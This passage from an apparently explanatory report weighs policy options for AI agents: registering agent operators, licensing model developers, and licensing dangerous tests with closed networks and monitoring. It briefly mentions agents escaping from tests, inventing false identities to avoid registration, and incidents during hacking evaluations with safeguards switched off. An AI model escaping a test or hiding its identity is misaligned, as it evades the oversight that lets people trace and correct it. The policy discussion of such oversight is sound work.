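Shambaugh might have had someone to sue if operators had been required to register their agents. The register could keep operators' names confidential unless a court asked for them. Lowenstein Sandler now advises companies to ask whether their software pipelines allow for packages from autonomous systems "with no registered human principal".

Criminals would not register, and an agent that escapes from a test or invents a false identity would not attach its identifier. Registration would also burden hobbyists and people with good reasons to stay anonymous. The argument for it is that many harmful agents belong to careless people who might follow a simple rule, particularly if large platforms refused unregistered agents. Rathbun's operator had set up separate accounts for the agent and eventually came forward, so they might have followed such a rule. A platform would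 still have to recognise an agent before it could ask for a registration.

### Licensing developers

Under a licensing system, a developer would need the government's permission to train or release an advanced model. Executive Order 14409 sets up a voluntary scheme, in which developers can give the government access up to 30 days before other trusted partners. The section creating the scheme states that it does not authorise mandatory licences for new models. In Britain, eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026) reports that the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, defended voluntary testing but did not rule out making it compulsory.

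Requiring a licence to release a model would not have prevented several of the worst incidents, because they happened during testing, before release. It might even have led to more of them, because a regulator would probably ask for the same kind of hacking exercises before approving a release. AISI's own test also shows that putting a government body in charge does not guarantee safe conditions.

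A licence could instead cover dangerous tests. A laboratory would have to prove that its network was closed and that somebody was monitoring the agents before it switched off their safeguards. The attorneys general made a similar demand when they told OpenAI to stop its hacking evaluations until it could run them responsibly. Inspections would delay some research but would affect almost nobody who uses agents to write code or publish text.
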